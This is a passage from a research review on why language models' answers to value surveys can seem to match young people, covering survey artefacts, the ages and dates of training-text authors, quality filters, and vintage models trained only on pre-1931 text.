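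A model can become extreme without leaning towards any group. Suppose 65% of the young and 45% of the old agree with a statement, so that 55% of the public agrees. A model that always gives the majority's answer will agree every time. It is then 35 percentage points from the young and 55 from the old, so it looks young even though it has copied the majority view of the whole public. Some fine-tuned models behave like this. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Its approval of Joe Biden was above 99%, which exaggerated his support among Democrats.

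The effect doesn't always favour the young. Text-davinci-003 gave the most lopsided answers of the nine models, but over the full set of questions they matched young and old respondents almost equally well. Perhaps its extreme answers were closer to the young on some questions and to the old on others. If so, a survey's mix of questions can determine whether an extreme model looks young overall.

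Researchers could count a question as evidence that a model answers like young people only if its answer falls within the range of the age groups' averages. In the invented society, a score of 60 would count but 95 would not. Researchers would have to report the excluded answers separately, since a model whose answers fall outside the range on most questions is more seriously skewed than one that answers like a 30-year-old.

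### Machine bias

Models' answers tend to stay close to one point even when the models are given a full description of a respondent. Julien Boelaert and colleagues called this "machine bias" in 2025. They grouped World Values Survey respondents by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, which gave 687 groups for most questions. They described members of each group to a model in the style of an interview and asked it about happiness, politics, religious attendance or trust.

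The models' answers varied far too little between groups. On happiness, the typical difference between two groups was 0.115 in the survey but only 0.033 in Mixtral's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's error for a group depended mostly on how far that group's answers were from the model's average answer. The groups that a model matched best changed arbitrarily across topics and models.

The last two results are connected. If a model gives everybody nearly the same answer, the best-represented group on each question is the one whose own answers happen to be closest to it. That group might be retired Swedes on happiness and young Germans on religion, with no common cause in the training text. The lean towards the young could partly be a series of such coincidences, especially since questions within a category are related and their results can all lean the same way.

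da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, repeated the analysis with newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They scored each model's accuracy for individual groups and, separately, whether the groups that differ most in the survey were also the ones that differed most in the model's answers. For both scores, 1 is perfect. Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, the median accuracy was 0.83 and the median for the pattern of differences was 0.06.

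High accuracy was not much of an achievement, because in 157 of the 164 combinations the model did no better than a rule that ignored each respondent's description and predicted the survey average for everyone. The rule did have the advantage of using the human answers. Too little variation was one problem, but some models also exaggerated the differences between groups on religious attendance and trust, and usually assigned them to the wrong groups.

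Boelaert's design tests models that are given a described person to imitate, so it doesn't directly measure how a chatbot leans without one. But Santurkar and colleagues found similar inconsistency without descriptions. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to liberals overall but to conservatives on religion. Depending on the model, the group that matched best overall was also the best match on 39% to 62% of topics. A claim that a model "answers like the young" is therefore safer for a named topic than for its values in general.

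### Changes of wording and refusals

Averaging over different wordings can also make a model seem to answer like a particular age group. On 45 questions in Liu and colleagues' study, including some about economic equality and sexual freedom, fewer than four of the eight wordings produced the model's most common answer. If a model rates casual sex at 2 out of 10 in response to four wordings and at 9 in response to the other four, its average is 5.5. That may be close to the average of some middle-aged group, although none of the model's eight replies was.

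Refusals cause a similar problem. If a model refuses to answer six of eight wordings, its average is based on only the other two. Santurkar and colleagues likewise excluded the probability of refusing and rescaled the rest, so an option the model would seldom choose could count as its main opinion. This made little difference for OpenAI's later models, which refused only about 2% to 4% of multiple-choice questions. But a chatbot that picks an option in a test may well decline to take sides in conversation. Santurkar and colleagues say it is an open question whether opinions measured by multiple choice carry over to ordinary use.

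Some measurements are much more stable than others. Liu, Kaneko and Chu had models estimate percentages for a population. When they shuffled the order of the options, the models' similarity to different countries hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.96 between the old and new scores. Answers change more easily when a model plays a single person.

### Telling a model its age

Giving a model an age does not reliably correct a lean towards the young. Liu and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with those of American respondents after adding a sentence such as "Suppose you are from [country] and your age is between" two limits to the prompt. In eight of the 13 categories, ChatGPT came no closer to the age group it was supposed to imitate. It did better on some individual questions. When the prompt gave an older age, for instance, ChatGPT reported listening to radio news more often,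 as older Americans do.

Santurkar and colleagues tested prompts for 22 groups, none of them an age group. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group in the prompt, but the groups a model had matched badly at first usually still had a worse match than the others.

*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) tested three recent models against a 2022 European survey. Loneliness is not a value, but it makes a good test because the facts contradict the stereotype that older people are lonelier. In France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, people aged 18 to 34 were lonelier than people aged 65 and over. The researchers had each model repeatedly answer three questions as a person of a given age and country, then added the answers into a score from 3 to 9. They also asked the models directly for the distribution of scores in each age group.

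The table gives the older group's average minus the younger group's. A negative number means that the young are lonelier.

| Country | Survey | Mistral Small 4, as a person | DeepSeek V4 Flash, as a person | GPT-5.6 Terra, as a person | GPT-5.6 Terra, direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | −1.00 | 0.93 | −0.93 | −0.23 | −0.95 |
| Italy | −0.89 | 1.23 | −0.86 | 0.65 | −0.85 |
| Poland | −1.10 | 1.37 | −0.63 | 0.39 | −0.59 |
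| Sweden | −1.30 | 0.03 | −0.74 | −0.47 | −0.69 |

Mistral rated older people as lonelier than younger people in all four countries, though only barely in Sweden, and Terra did so in two, mainly because both models greatly overestimated older people's loneliness. DeepSeek correctly rated younger people as lonelier in every country. It underestimated the loneliness of both groups, but in France and Italy it did so by similar amounts, so its estimate of the gap between them was nearly right. Stating an age made Mistral's estimates of the group averages less accurate in every country than leaving it out.

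The results also depended on the wording of the introduction and the order of the answer options, neither of which should matter. With slightly different introductions to the same questions, Terra's gap for Sweden ranged from −1.70 to 0.90. In a small additional test in France, reversing the order of the answer options changed Terra's gap from positive to negative.

Terra's direct estimates for France and Italy were almost exactly right, so the model had accurate information about loneliness and age that its imitations of individual people did not reflect. Those imitations exaggerated pensioners' loneliness, which fits the familiar stereotype of lonely old people, although Li and colleagues point out that their design can't show that the stereotype caused the exaggeration. Mistral's direct estimates were also better than its imitations, but still missed most of the gap.

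Direct estimates also do better on political questions. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions, with Americans grouped by race, gender and ideology. In 77% of cases, asking for the distribution of a group's answers gave a better match than simulating 20 individuals, largely because the simulated individuals agreed with each other too much. A model's failure to imitate a 70-year-old is therefore poor evidence that its training text lacked information about 70-year-olds.

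*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared describing a group in a prompt with fine-tuning on the group's own writing, using 193 World Values Survey questions. One model was prompted to answer as, among others, "old people" or "people over 30". The other, OpinionGPT, had separate versions fine-tuned on posts from Reddit forums where members of such groups answer questions. The fine-tuned versions came closer to the human answers on individual questions. Prompting was slightly better at reproducing which answers rise and fall together from group to group, but neither method did this well.

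The age comparison was slightly unfair to prompting. The Reddit forum for old people counts anyone born in or before 1980, and the researchers chose their survey respondents by the same rule. Some of those respondents were only 37 when the seventh wave began, but a model prompted with the words "old people" will probably imitate someone much older.

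## Corpus studies: who wrote the training text, and when

The base models OpenAI described in 2020 matched Americans under 30 slightly better than Americans over 65, possibly because young people wrote much of their training text. Testing that explanation requires the authors' ages, which very few web pages state. Dates are easier to find, but a page's date can differ by years from when someone wrote the text.

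Longpre and colleagues compiled the sources of text for well-known models. "Other" in the table covers computer code and academic text.

| Model | Web pages | Books | Wikipedia | Forums, social media and conversations | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 82% | 16% | 3% | – | – |
| LLaMA (Meta) | 82% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 2% | 7% |
| PaLM (Google) | 28% | 13% | 4% | 50% | 5% |

The people who wrote PaLM's training text were probably younger than those who wrote GPT-3's or LLaMA's, since half of PaLM's text came from forums, social media and conversations. All three models are several years old, and many developers don't document how they choose their training text.

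### Wikipedia and Reddit

In 2011 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, surveyed over 5,000 logged-in editors. It found that 53% of them were under 30, including 13% aged 12 to 17, and 28% were 40 or older. Editors have probably got older on average since then. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers, reports that the number of new contributors has fallen 36% since 2016 while total edits have increased. If the same people keep editing and fewer newcomers join, the average age rises.

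The Wikimedia Foundation's latest full survey of contributors ran in March and April 2024, according to its *Community Insights* page. But Bayer (2024) noted in *New survey of over 100,000 Wikipedia users* that the Foundation has not released the data behind these surveys. A Foundation staff member replied that the demographic answers are the most sensitive part, because someone could combine them with Wikipedia's public editing records to identify respondents. Outside researchers therefore can't match editors' ages to the text they wrote.

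That match matters because a survey of editors shows how many people are in each age group, not how much text each group wrote. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, cite research showing that a relatively small number of people are responsible for most of Wikipedia's content. If those people are mostly over 40, older editors could have written most of the text even if most editors are young.

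The best figures for Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums, describe its users. *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,022 American adults, 26% of whom used Reddit, up from 18% in 2021. Among adults under 30, roughly half did, according to Axios' *Social media users flee X, flock to TikTok and Reddit* (2025). Since adults under 30 are about a fifth of American adults, they would make up nearly 40% of Reddit's adult American users. Gururangan and colleagues put that share at 59% for 2016. The two figures come from different surveys, but they suggest that Reddit's users have become older. If so, Reddit text from 2016 has younger authors than Reddit text from 2025.

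Many users read without posting, and the survey left out teenagers and people outside the United States. Reddit use also varies with education and party. About four in ten college graduates use the site, compared with 15% of people with no more than a high school diploma, and Democrats use it more than Republicans. A model trained heavily on Reddit might therefore give answers typical of young people on some questions because the people who posted there were educated or liberal.

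### Books, news and other web pages

Gururangan and colleagues describe book and news authors by nationality, race, sex and social position, but not by age. In Books3, a large collection of pirated e-books, the most common authors were British and American writers, especially of romances, mysteries and children's books. They include Danielle Steel (born 1947) and L. Ron Hubbard (1911–1986). Book authors are probably older than people who post on Reddit, since few people publish a book in their teens or early twenties, but this is a guess based on typical careers.

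Young people can also influence a corpus without writing any of it. OpenAI built the training text for GPT-2, an early model, from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Gururangan and colleagues examined OpenWebText, a public imitation of that corpus, and found that its largest sources were news sites such as the BBC and the Guardian. Suppose two newspaper columnists are both 60, and one writes things that 25-year-olds like to share. That columnist's articles will appear in the corpus more often, so the text by 60-year-olds will contain younger opinions than 60-year-olds typically hold, which a count of author ages would not show.

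Much of the web has no individual author whose age would be meaningful. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million English-language websites that had a page describing their creator. Organisations ran about three quarters of the sites. A company's description of its services may have several authors, and it seldom expresses views on value questions such as casual sex. Such pages probably matter less for these questions than their share of the text suggests.

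### The Blog Authorship Corpus

In one rare collection, the authors gave their ages. The Blog Authorship Corpus contains 681,288 posts by 19,320 people who wrote on blogger.com, and its compilers gathered the posts in August 2004. Thakur and Tickoo (2023), in *Text2Gender*, break it down by age:

| Age | Bloggers | Posts | Posts per blogger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–17 | 8,240 | 236,024 | 29 |
| 23–27 | 8,086 | 321,447 | 40 |
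| 33–47 | 2,994 | 98,056 | 33 |

(The posts in the table add up to about 4% less than the stated total.)

Nearly 85% of these bloggers were under 28, but this figure can't be applied to bloggers in general. The compilers evidently chose whom to include, because the corpus has nobody aged 18 to 22, 28 to 32 or over 47, and it has equal numbers of men and women in every age group. The table does show that an age group's share of the people can differ from its share of the texts. Teenagers were 43% of the bloggers and wrote 36% of the posts.

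Each post also has a date, so a researcher could estimate the views in each group's posts and fill in several cells for the early 2000s. But, as with a single survey, the posts cover too short a period to separate age effects from cohort effects. The teenagers are now in their late thirties, but a model trained on their posts would still learn from what they wrote at school.

### Guessing an author's age from the text

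Where authors don't state their age, researchers can try to infer it. Thakur and Tickoo trained a classifier on the blog posts and report that it chose the right age group 84.2% of the time. That figure is hard to trust, because they present their results as a table of true and false positives and negatives, which suits two groups, when there were three. They also describe splitting the data into training and test sets by post rather than by blogger. If the same person's posts were in both sets, the classifier could score well by recognising individual bloggers. The gaps of five years or more between the age groups also make the task easier.

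An imperfect classifier can still be useful here, because the weighted-average formula needs only each group's share of the text. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 84% of young authors' documents and the same share of old authors'. If young authors wrote 20% of a corpus, the classifier will label about 30% of it as young (0.84 × 20% + 0.16 × 80%). A researcher who knows the error rates can work back to the true 20%. But error rates measured on personal blogs from 2004 may be badly wrong for news articles or product reviews.

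*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, October 2026) shows how much the style of a text can matter. It uses three handwritten answers by a male aged 17, a woman aged 28 and a man aged 45 to a college biology exam question, "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, while the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets. Lee chose the answers because they go against the usual association of formal writing with age.

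Six models had to match the answers to the three authors. In a separate test without a list of authors, they had to estimate each writer's age. Lee counted an estimate for the 17-year-old as correct if it was within three years or was a range that included 17.

| Model | 17-year-old's answer matched correctly | Age estimated correctly without a list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 33 of 36 | 26% |
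| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 of 17 | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20 of 40 | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 of 42 | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 8 of 42 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 4 of 42 | 0% |

Claude Fable 5 nearly always matched the teenager's answer correctly, but its overall accuracy on the three answers fell from 94% to 69% when the prompt mentioned that they came from a community-college biology final. The estimates made without a list are more relevant to a corpus, because web pages don't come with a short list of possible authors. Every model usually got those estimates wrong. The models' stated confidence would not help much in picking out the reliable guesses, because it rose with accuracy only for Claude, and only weakly.

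Three texts on one topic can't give an error rate for the web, and Lee does not claim they do. The labels also combined age with sex, so a model might have matched an answer to the 28-year-old because the writing seemed feminine. Lee did not compare the models with human readers, who might do no better. Still, if a classifier treats formal writing as a sign of age, it will overestimate the age of students who write carefully and underestimate the age of pensioners who write casually. Its errors would then differ between Wikipedia and Reddit, the kind of sources a researcher would want to compare.

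### What quality filters remove

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3. Like Google's filter for PaLM and GLaM, it favours pages that resemble chosen sources, in this case books, Wikipedia and OpenWebText. The researchers applied it to 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in 1,410 American high school newspapers.

The filter gave school articles lower scores than professional news. Among opinion pieces, those with words like "I" or "you" scored 5 percentage points lower than those without, and doubling an article's length added 9 points. Articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Articles from larger schools, and from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas, also scored higher.

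All the students were teenagers, so age can't explain the differences between schools. It might partly explain the gap between students and professional journalists, but the professionals also had training and editors, and the filter was trained on a corpus full of professional news. Gururangan and colleagues did not consider individual authors, so they can't separate these causes. Whatever the reason, a filter of this kind probably removes a good deal of teenage writing.

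Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters on their 10.3 million websites. They measured topics, locations, and occupations and other social roles, but not age, though some of the roles give a rough indication of it. A filter modelled on Wikipedia, set to discard the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, discarded about 20% of those by people who called themselves "momma" or "mama". When set to keep only the top 10%, the same filter kept 32% of pages by conductors, and a filter modelled on pages that Reddit users had linked to kept 43% of pages by game developers. Filters therefore probably change the mix of ages, in different directions depending on the text that developers choose as a model of quality. Roles are a poor substitute for age, however, because people of very different ages can share one: many mothers are 25 and many are 60.

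Personal websites survived the filters more often than organisations' websites, so formal writing was not always an advantage. One set of simple rules, for example, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages, partly because organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive.

Quality filters can also change the mix of dates in a corpus. Longpre and colleagues compared versions of the same web corpus from different years and found that measured text quality was lower in the later versions. A filter with a fixed quality cutoff would therefore remove more of the recent text than of the older text.

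### Dating web pages

C4 is a widely used corpus of English web pages from a 2019 crawl (a large automated download). *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) estimated the age of a million C4 pages from the date the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, first recorded each address. By this measure, 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, but a significant number were 10 to 20 years older than the crawl.

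The first recorded date can be earlier or later than the date the text was written. The Internet Archive may have first saved a newspaper's home page in 2001, while the text in C4 is from 2019. The scan of Mannheim's essay would be dated to the twenty-first century, long after he wrote it. The archive had no record for about 35% of the addresses in C4.

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) examined several large corpora and found reliable creation dates in only two, S2ORC and peS2o, which consist of academic papers. The dates in most of the others showed when a document entered the collection.

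Collection dates tend to make text look newer than it is. The error can be measured with Wikipedia, which keeps every past version of its articles. *Dated Data* (2024) reports that a 2023 crawl contains many versions of Wikipedia articles from as far back as 2016, because other websites copy articles and don't update them. In RedPajama, an open training corpus, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, even though the developers had added a recent copy of all of Wikipedia. A model trained on RedPajama was best at predicting the wording of versions from mid-2019. If moral opinions in the text were out of date by a similar amount, such as four years, a model's answer in the invented society would be 2.4 points lower, because agreement there rises by 0.6 points a year.

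Removing duplicates can add to the error. RedPajama's second version combines crawls from many years. Its developers started with the newest crawl and worked backwards, deleting pages they had already seen, so a page unchanged since 2012 would remain only in the newest crawl that contained it. *RedPajama* (2024) also shows far fewer documents from the crawls of 2014 to 2016, by up to a factor of ten for German. That drop is too large to reflect how much German people wrote in those years, and the developers think the crawler was probably working from a different list of starting addresses.

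Even a rough collection date affects how well a model performs. Longpre and colleagues built versions of C4 that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, pretrained a model on each, and tested the models on news, tweets and scientific papers from different years. Each year between the pretraining text and the test lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points, and fine-tuning on examples from the right year did not remove the loss. Each year between the fine-tuning examples and the test lowered scores more, by about 2.8 points. None of the tests measured values, and the models were fine-tuned on specific tasks, not on ratings of a chatbot's answers. Still, the results suggest that the dates in a corpus of many billions of words do not necessarily outweigh those in a much smaller fine-tuning dataset.

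### Text from before the web

A text from 1920 can be in a training corpus only if somebody preserved it, scanned it and had the right to share it. *What Do Language Models Know About the Past?*, presented in August 2026, provides indirect evidence of how unevenly training corpora cover different periods. Six models estimated how many Americans worked in each occupation between 1850 and 2024, and the researchers compared the estimates with census data. All six did well for 1850 to 1880 and from 1950 on, but worse for 1900 to 1940.

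The researchers suspect that the models had seen less text about the early twentieth century, because many sources are still under copyright and there was no internet to document the period. Copyright explains the 1930s better than the 1900s, since American books published before 1931 are now out of copyright. Occupations may also have been harder to estimate in decades when workers were moving from farms to factories and offices. A gap like this would mean that a model had learned its values more from the Victorians than from the people who grew up between the world wars.

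The old text that survives is probably not a representative sample of ages either. Libraries kept books, newspapers and sermons, mostly by established adults, and threw away or never received most of what teenagers wrote. The web has let teenagers publish as easily as established adults. If so, author age and text date are correlated in the corpus, and removing old text would also remove a disproportionate amount of text by older authors, as it did in the worked example.

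### Text written by models

A growing share of new text comes from language models, so the extra row for text without an author age matters for pretraining as well as fine-tuning. C4 predates ChatGPT by three years, so its proportions are a poor guide to those of a corpus collected in 2026. If text with the views of the worked example's finished model, which scores 60, replaced a fifth of the corpus, the next base model's score would rise from 54.8 to about 55.8 (0.8 × 54.8 + 0.2 × 60).

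That extra point originally came from fine-tuning. The raters and written principles behind one model can influence the pretraining of later models, including other companies'. This makes comparing base and fine-tuned models less useful for separating the influence of authors from that of raters. The comparison worked better for the base models of 2020, whose training text contained little writing by chatbots.

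Model-written text can also mislead researchers about dates and ages. A chatbot's article may be correctly dated 2026 but repeat opinions from text written in 2019. Chatbots often write formally, so an age classifier that associates formality with maturity might attribute their text to middle-aged authors. When a person has edited a chatbot's draft, it is unclear how much weight to give that person's age.

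### How many cells can researchers fill in?

The available age figures give only a rough idea of how much training text young people wrote. If people under 30 wrote 53% of the Wikipedia text, matching their share of editors in 2011, and 38% of the text from forums, social media and conversations, matching their estimated share of Reddit's American users in 2025, the rest is still unknown. Young people might have written none of it or all of it, so their share of the whole corpus could be anywhere from 3% to 97% for LLaMA's mix of sources and from 21% to 67% for PaLM's. Since about a fifth of American adults are under 30, PaLM's text would lean young unless young people wrote almost none of the web pages and books. But this assumes that Reddit's users are typical of everyone who writes on forums and social media, and that the young ones write as much as the old ones.

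Text dates are easier to establish than author ages. Researchers can place most web text within a decade or so, though not reliably within a year. The two are rarely known together, except in small labelled collections like the blogs of 2004. Wikipedia could fill some of this gap, because every edit has a date and the Wikimedia Foundation's staff say they are open to sharing survey data with researchers who sign a confidentiality agreement. However, its rules against expressing opinions make it an odd place to look for the values of different generations.

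Web corpora consist mostly of recent text, if "recent" means the past ten or fifteen years. That would help explain why models resemble the respondents of recent survey waves more than earlier ones, but it is a poor explanation for the lean towards the young that Liu and colleagues reported, at least for FLAN-T5. Google pretrained the model behind FLAN-T5 on C4. The newest pages in C4 were only about two years newer than the American survey interviews of 2017, and many other pages were older than the interviews. Young authors remain a plausible cause of the lean, but nobody has measured the ages of the people who wrote the pages in C4.

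## Training experiments with text from a single period

Researchers can study how the date of a text affects a model without knowing who wrote it. They train one copy of the model on text from the 1950s and another on text from the 2010s, then ask both the same questions. Differences in the answers may not come from date alone, because the people who wrote in the 2010s were also born later and may have been older or younger when they wrote than the 1950s writers were.

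### Bestselling novels by decade

For *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) collected 593 novels from American bestseller lists of 1950 to 2019. They divided this collection, BookPAGE, into seven decades of 64 to 97 books each. They then fine-tuned three chat models (Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mistral's Mixtral) to continue passages from the novels, using a separate copy of each model for each decade, which gave 21 fine-tuned models.

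The researchers gave each copy unfinished sentences, such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", and collected 50 completions of each sentence. GPT-4 then classified the person in each completion. Llama made the chief executive a woman in 8% of completions after training on novels from the 1950s and in 22% after training on novels from the 2010s. The table gives the same comparison for several sentences and all three models.

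| Completion | Llama 3, 1950s → 2010s | Gemini, 1950s → 2010s | Mixtral, 1950s → 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive is a woman | 8% → 22% | 20% → 22% | 14% → 30% |
| A woman looks after the house | 50% → 18% | 34% → 16% | 32% → 28% |
| A woman is engaged to a woman | 2% → 12% | 2% → 10% | 16% → 22% |
| A man is engaged to a man | 2% → 22% | 6% → 10% | 2% → 34% |
| Brilliant mathematician is Black | 28% → 6% | 20% → 34% | 14% → 10% |
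| Person who defaced a monument is Muslim | 22% → 48% | 22% → 32% | 38% → 42% |

Only some of the trends hold across all three models, although Madhusudan and colleagues describe them as consistent. Same-sex engagements became more common in all three, and women looking after the house became less common. But Black mathematicians became rarer in Llama's completions and more common in Gemini's. The result for chief executives is also less certain than it appears. The share of women rose from 8% to 22% in Llama's completions, or from 4 to 11 out of 50, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time. Gemini's share reached 32% with novels from the 2000s, then fell.

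Later text did not make the models more tolerant on every subject. Llama blamed a Muslim for defacing the monument in 26% of completions after training on novels from the 1990s and in 38% after training on novels from the 2000s. The researchers think the increase likely reflects attitudes after the September 11, 2001, attacks. For Mixtral, however, the share fell from 44% to 36%.

Some of these tendencies could have been present before fine-tuning. Madhusudan and colleagues first checked that the fine-tuning had worked. In answers from models trained on the 1950s novels, 17% to 23% of the names of people, places and organisations also occurred in those novels, compared with 0.4% to 1.5% for the original models. They then trained Gemini separately on novels that were in Books3, which may already have been in its training data, and on novels that were not in Books3. The overlap in names was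 about the same for both sets. They also argue that the books must be responsible because three different models produced similar stereotypes. For example, averaged over the decades, the nurse was a woman in 69% to 73% of completions.

That last argument is weak, since the original models had probably learned similar stereotypes from similar web pages. The experiment's design provides better evidence. All seven copies of Llama started out identical and went through the same training with different novels, so any difference between them too large to be chance must come from the books.

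Women may lead more companies in the later completions partly because women wrote a larger share of the later novels, and not only because of the books' dates. Male authors outnumbered female authors in every decade's lists, but by less in recent ones. The researchers recorded the novelists' sex, sexual orientation, race and religion, but not their age. The completions also show whom a model predicts in a role, which is different from a view about who should hold it, since a novelist who wants more women to run companies may still write about a firm run by a man.

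### A model that stops in 1930

BookPAGE further trains models that had already learned from the modern web on a small amount of old text. Developers of a vintage language model instead pretrain it only on text published before a chosen year. In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released a vintage model with 13 billion parameters (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff for copyright reasons.

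They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computation, but on FineWeb, a collection of recent web pages. The base versions of the two models don't differ in size, design or fine-tuning, as talkie and a commercial chatbot would, so comparing them is the nearest thing yet to the controlled comparison of text dates in the earlier list of decisive experiments. Talkie scored lower than its twin on standard tests, but leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models had similar scores on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

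In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared how well the twins fit the past, but did not compare their values. They wrote 866 questions with answers drawn from 187 texts of 1831 to 1930, including diaries, textbooks and trial records. For each question, they checked whether a model gave the real answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones. When filling in a missing phrase or sentence, talkie gave the real text the highest probability 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for its twin. The scores were closer on questions of knowledge and inference, at 44.0% for talkie and 34.1% for its twin.

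The missing passages were long enough for style to influence the result, and a value survey would have the same problem. Talkie may give a low probability to a modern phrase like "same-sex relationship" whatever opinion comes after it. A fair survey of the twins would need questions in words common in both periods, with short answers such as "right" and "wrong".

Even a well-worded survey would not isolate the effect of date, because the twins learned from different kinds of writing. A judge's ruling on a divorce and an anonymous post about one are likely to express different values even if they date from the same year. In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained another vintage model, with 1.2 billion parameters, on texts from 1800 to 1875. Parliamentary and legal texts made up 37% of the documents, and male pronouns outnumbered female ones by five to one. They attribute this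 ratio to men's dominance of print culture, which is surely part of the reason, but genre also matters, because Parliament and the courts were even more male than the rest of Victorian publishing. A corpus of novels from the same years would probably have a more even ratio.

Scanning errors are a second difference between the twins. All of talkie's text comes from scanned paper, and the software that turns scans into text makes many mistakes. In tests by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary scans achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Nobody has measured how the errors affect a model's values. A model that learned less from its text might spread its answers more evenly over the options, and would then look more moderate than the people who wrote the text.

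### Later text and modern judges

Vintage models also learn from text that their developers meant to exclude. A library may have misdated a book, or a modern editor may have added an introduction to an old one. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

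Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured this leakage while developing TypewriterLM, a vintage model with 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff. They asked several vintage models about 1,744 historical events. The chat version of talkie gave correct information about 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. When Luo and colleagues also required the right year, talkie's score for later events fell to zero. TypewriterLM's chat versions scored about 20% on earlier events and at most 0.6% on later ones. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a publication that began before 1913 and continued for decades, but that the library had filed under its starting date.

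These results suggest that little modern text got through. By the weighted-average formula, if 1% of a corpus came from after the cutoff and its authors scored 50 points higher on some moral question, the model's answer would rise by only half a point. But a question phrased in modern terms could give the leaked text far more weight, because hardly any of the older text would resemble the question. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values may have leaked into TypewriterLM without showing up in their tests. Attitudes to race, for example, are harder to test for than knowledge of the Civil Rights Act, because they aren't tied to a specific date.

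Fine-tuning adds more modern influence. Levine and colleagues first made question-and-answer pairs from period sources such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. To improve how well talkie followed instructions, they then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its replies and trained it on those judgments. Its average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this inevitably made talkie's behaviour less true to its period, and the smaller version ended up writing in a bullet-point style. If Claude also preferred replies with modern attitudes, the chat version of talkie would have more modern values than its base model.

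TypewriterLM's developers gave modern models less influence over the answers. They accepted a training answer only if its words came from a single passage published before 1914, apart from a short list of common words like "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand answers, and a fine-tuned copy of TypewriterLM wrote those for nearly 288,000 more. Modern models still had some influence because they helped to select the examples.

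### Talkie's moral verdicts

The closest thing to a value survey of a vintage model is part of an experiment on people. In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), 240 British and American adults talked to either the vintage model talkie or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and guessed its opinions on moral questions. The study tested whether talking to a vintage model would weaken the common belief that people used to be more moral, and found that it did. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to talkie lowered their rating of how much people valued kindness and honesty a century ago from 5.49 to 4.66, while those who talked to GPT-5.5 lowered theirs only from 5.54 to 5.39.

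To get each model's own answers for the guessing game, the researchers turned 12 old questions from Gallup polls and the General Social Survey into unfinished sentences about, for example, contraception, the death penalty, sex before marriage and women in high political office. Each model completed every sentence 25 times, and the researchers gave priority to the side that came up most often. Talkie and GPT-5.5 gave opposite answers on ten of the 12. Talkie's completions described hitting a misbehaving child as "justifiable" and marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

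The count of ten disagreements out of 12 overstates how much the models disagree in general. Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested subjects, and they picked the four General Social Survey questions from those on which American opinion had moved furthest. In 94 of 300 early attempts, GPT-5.5 judged the question itself instead of taking a side, so the researchers restricted it to positive or negative verdicts. Without this restriction, it would have declined to take a side more often and so disagreed with talkie less often.

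Talkie's verdicts are also unlikely to match what the public thought in 1930. Yakura and colleagues compared its answers to the eight Gallup questions with the majority view in the oldest polls available. Five answers matched, and tossing a coin would match four on average. The polls came after talkie's cutoff, in some cases by more than 30 years, so opinion may have changed. The people who wrote books and court decisions were also not a cross-section of the public.

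The paper sets out four conditions for drawing valid conclusions from such a comparison:

- The corpus has to support whatever the researchers claim about the period.
- No later information may enter through any part of the finished system, including its prompts and safety filters.
- The choice of questions and answers must not create the contrast that the researchers then report.
- The comparison model has to match the vintage model in everything except the feature that gets the credit.

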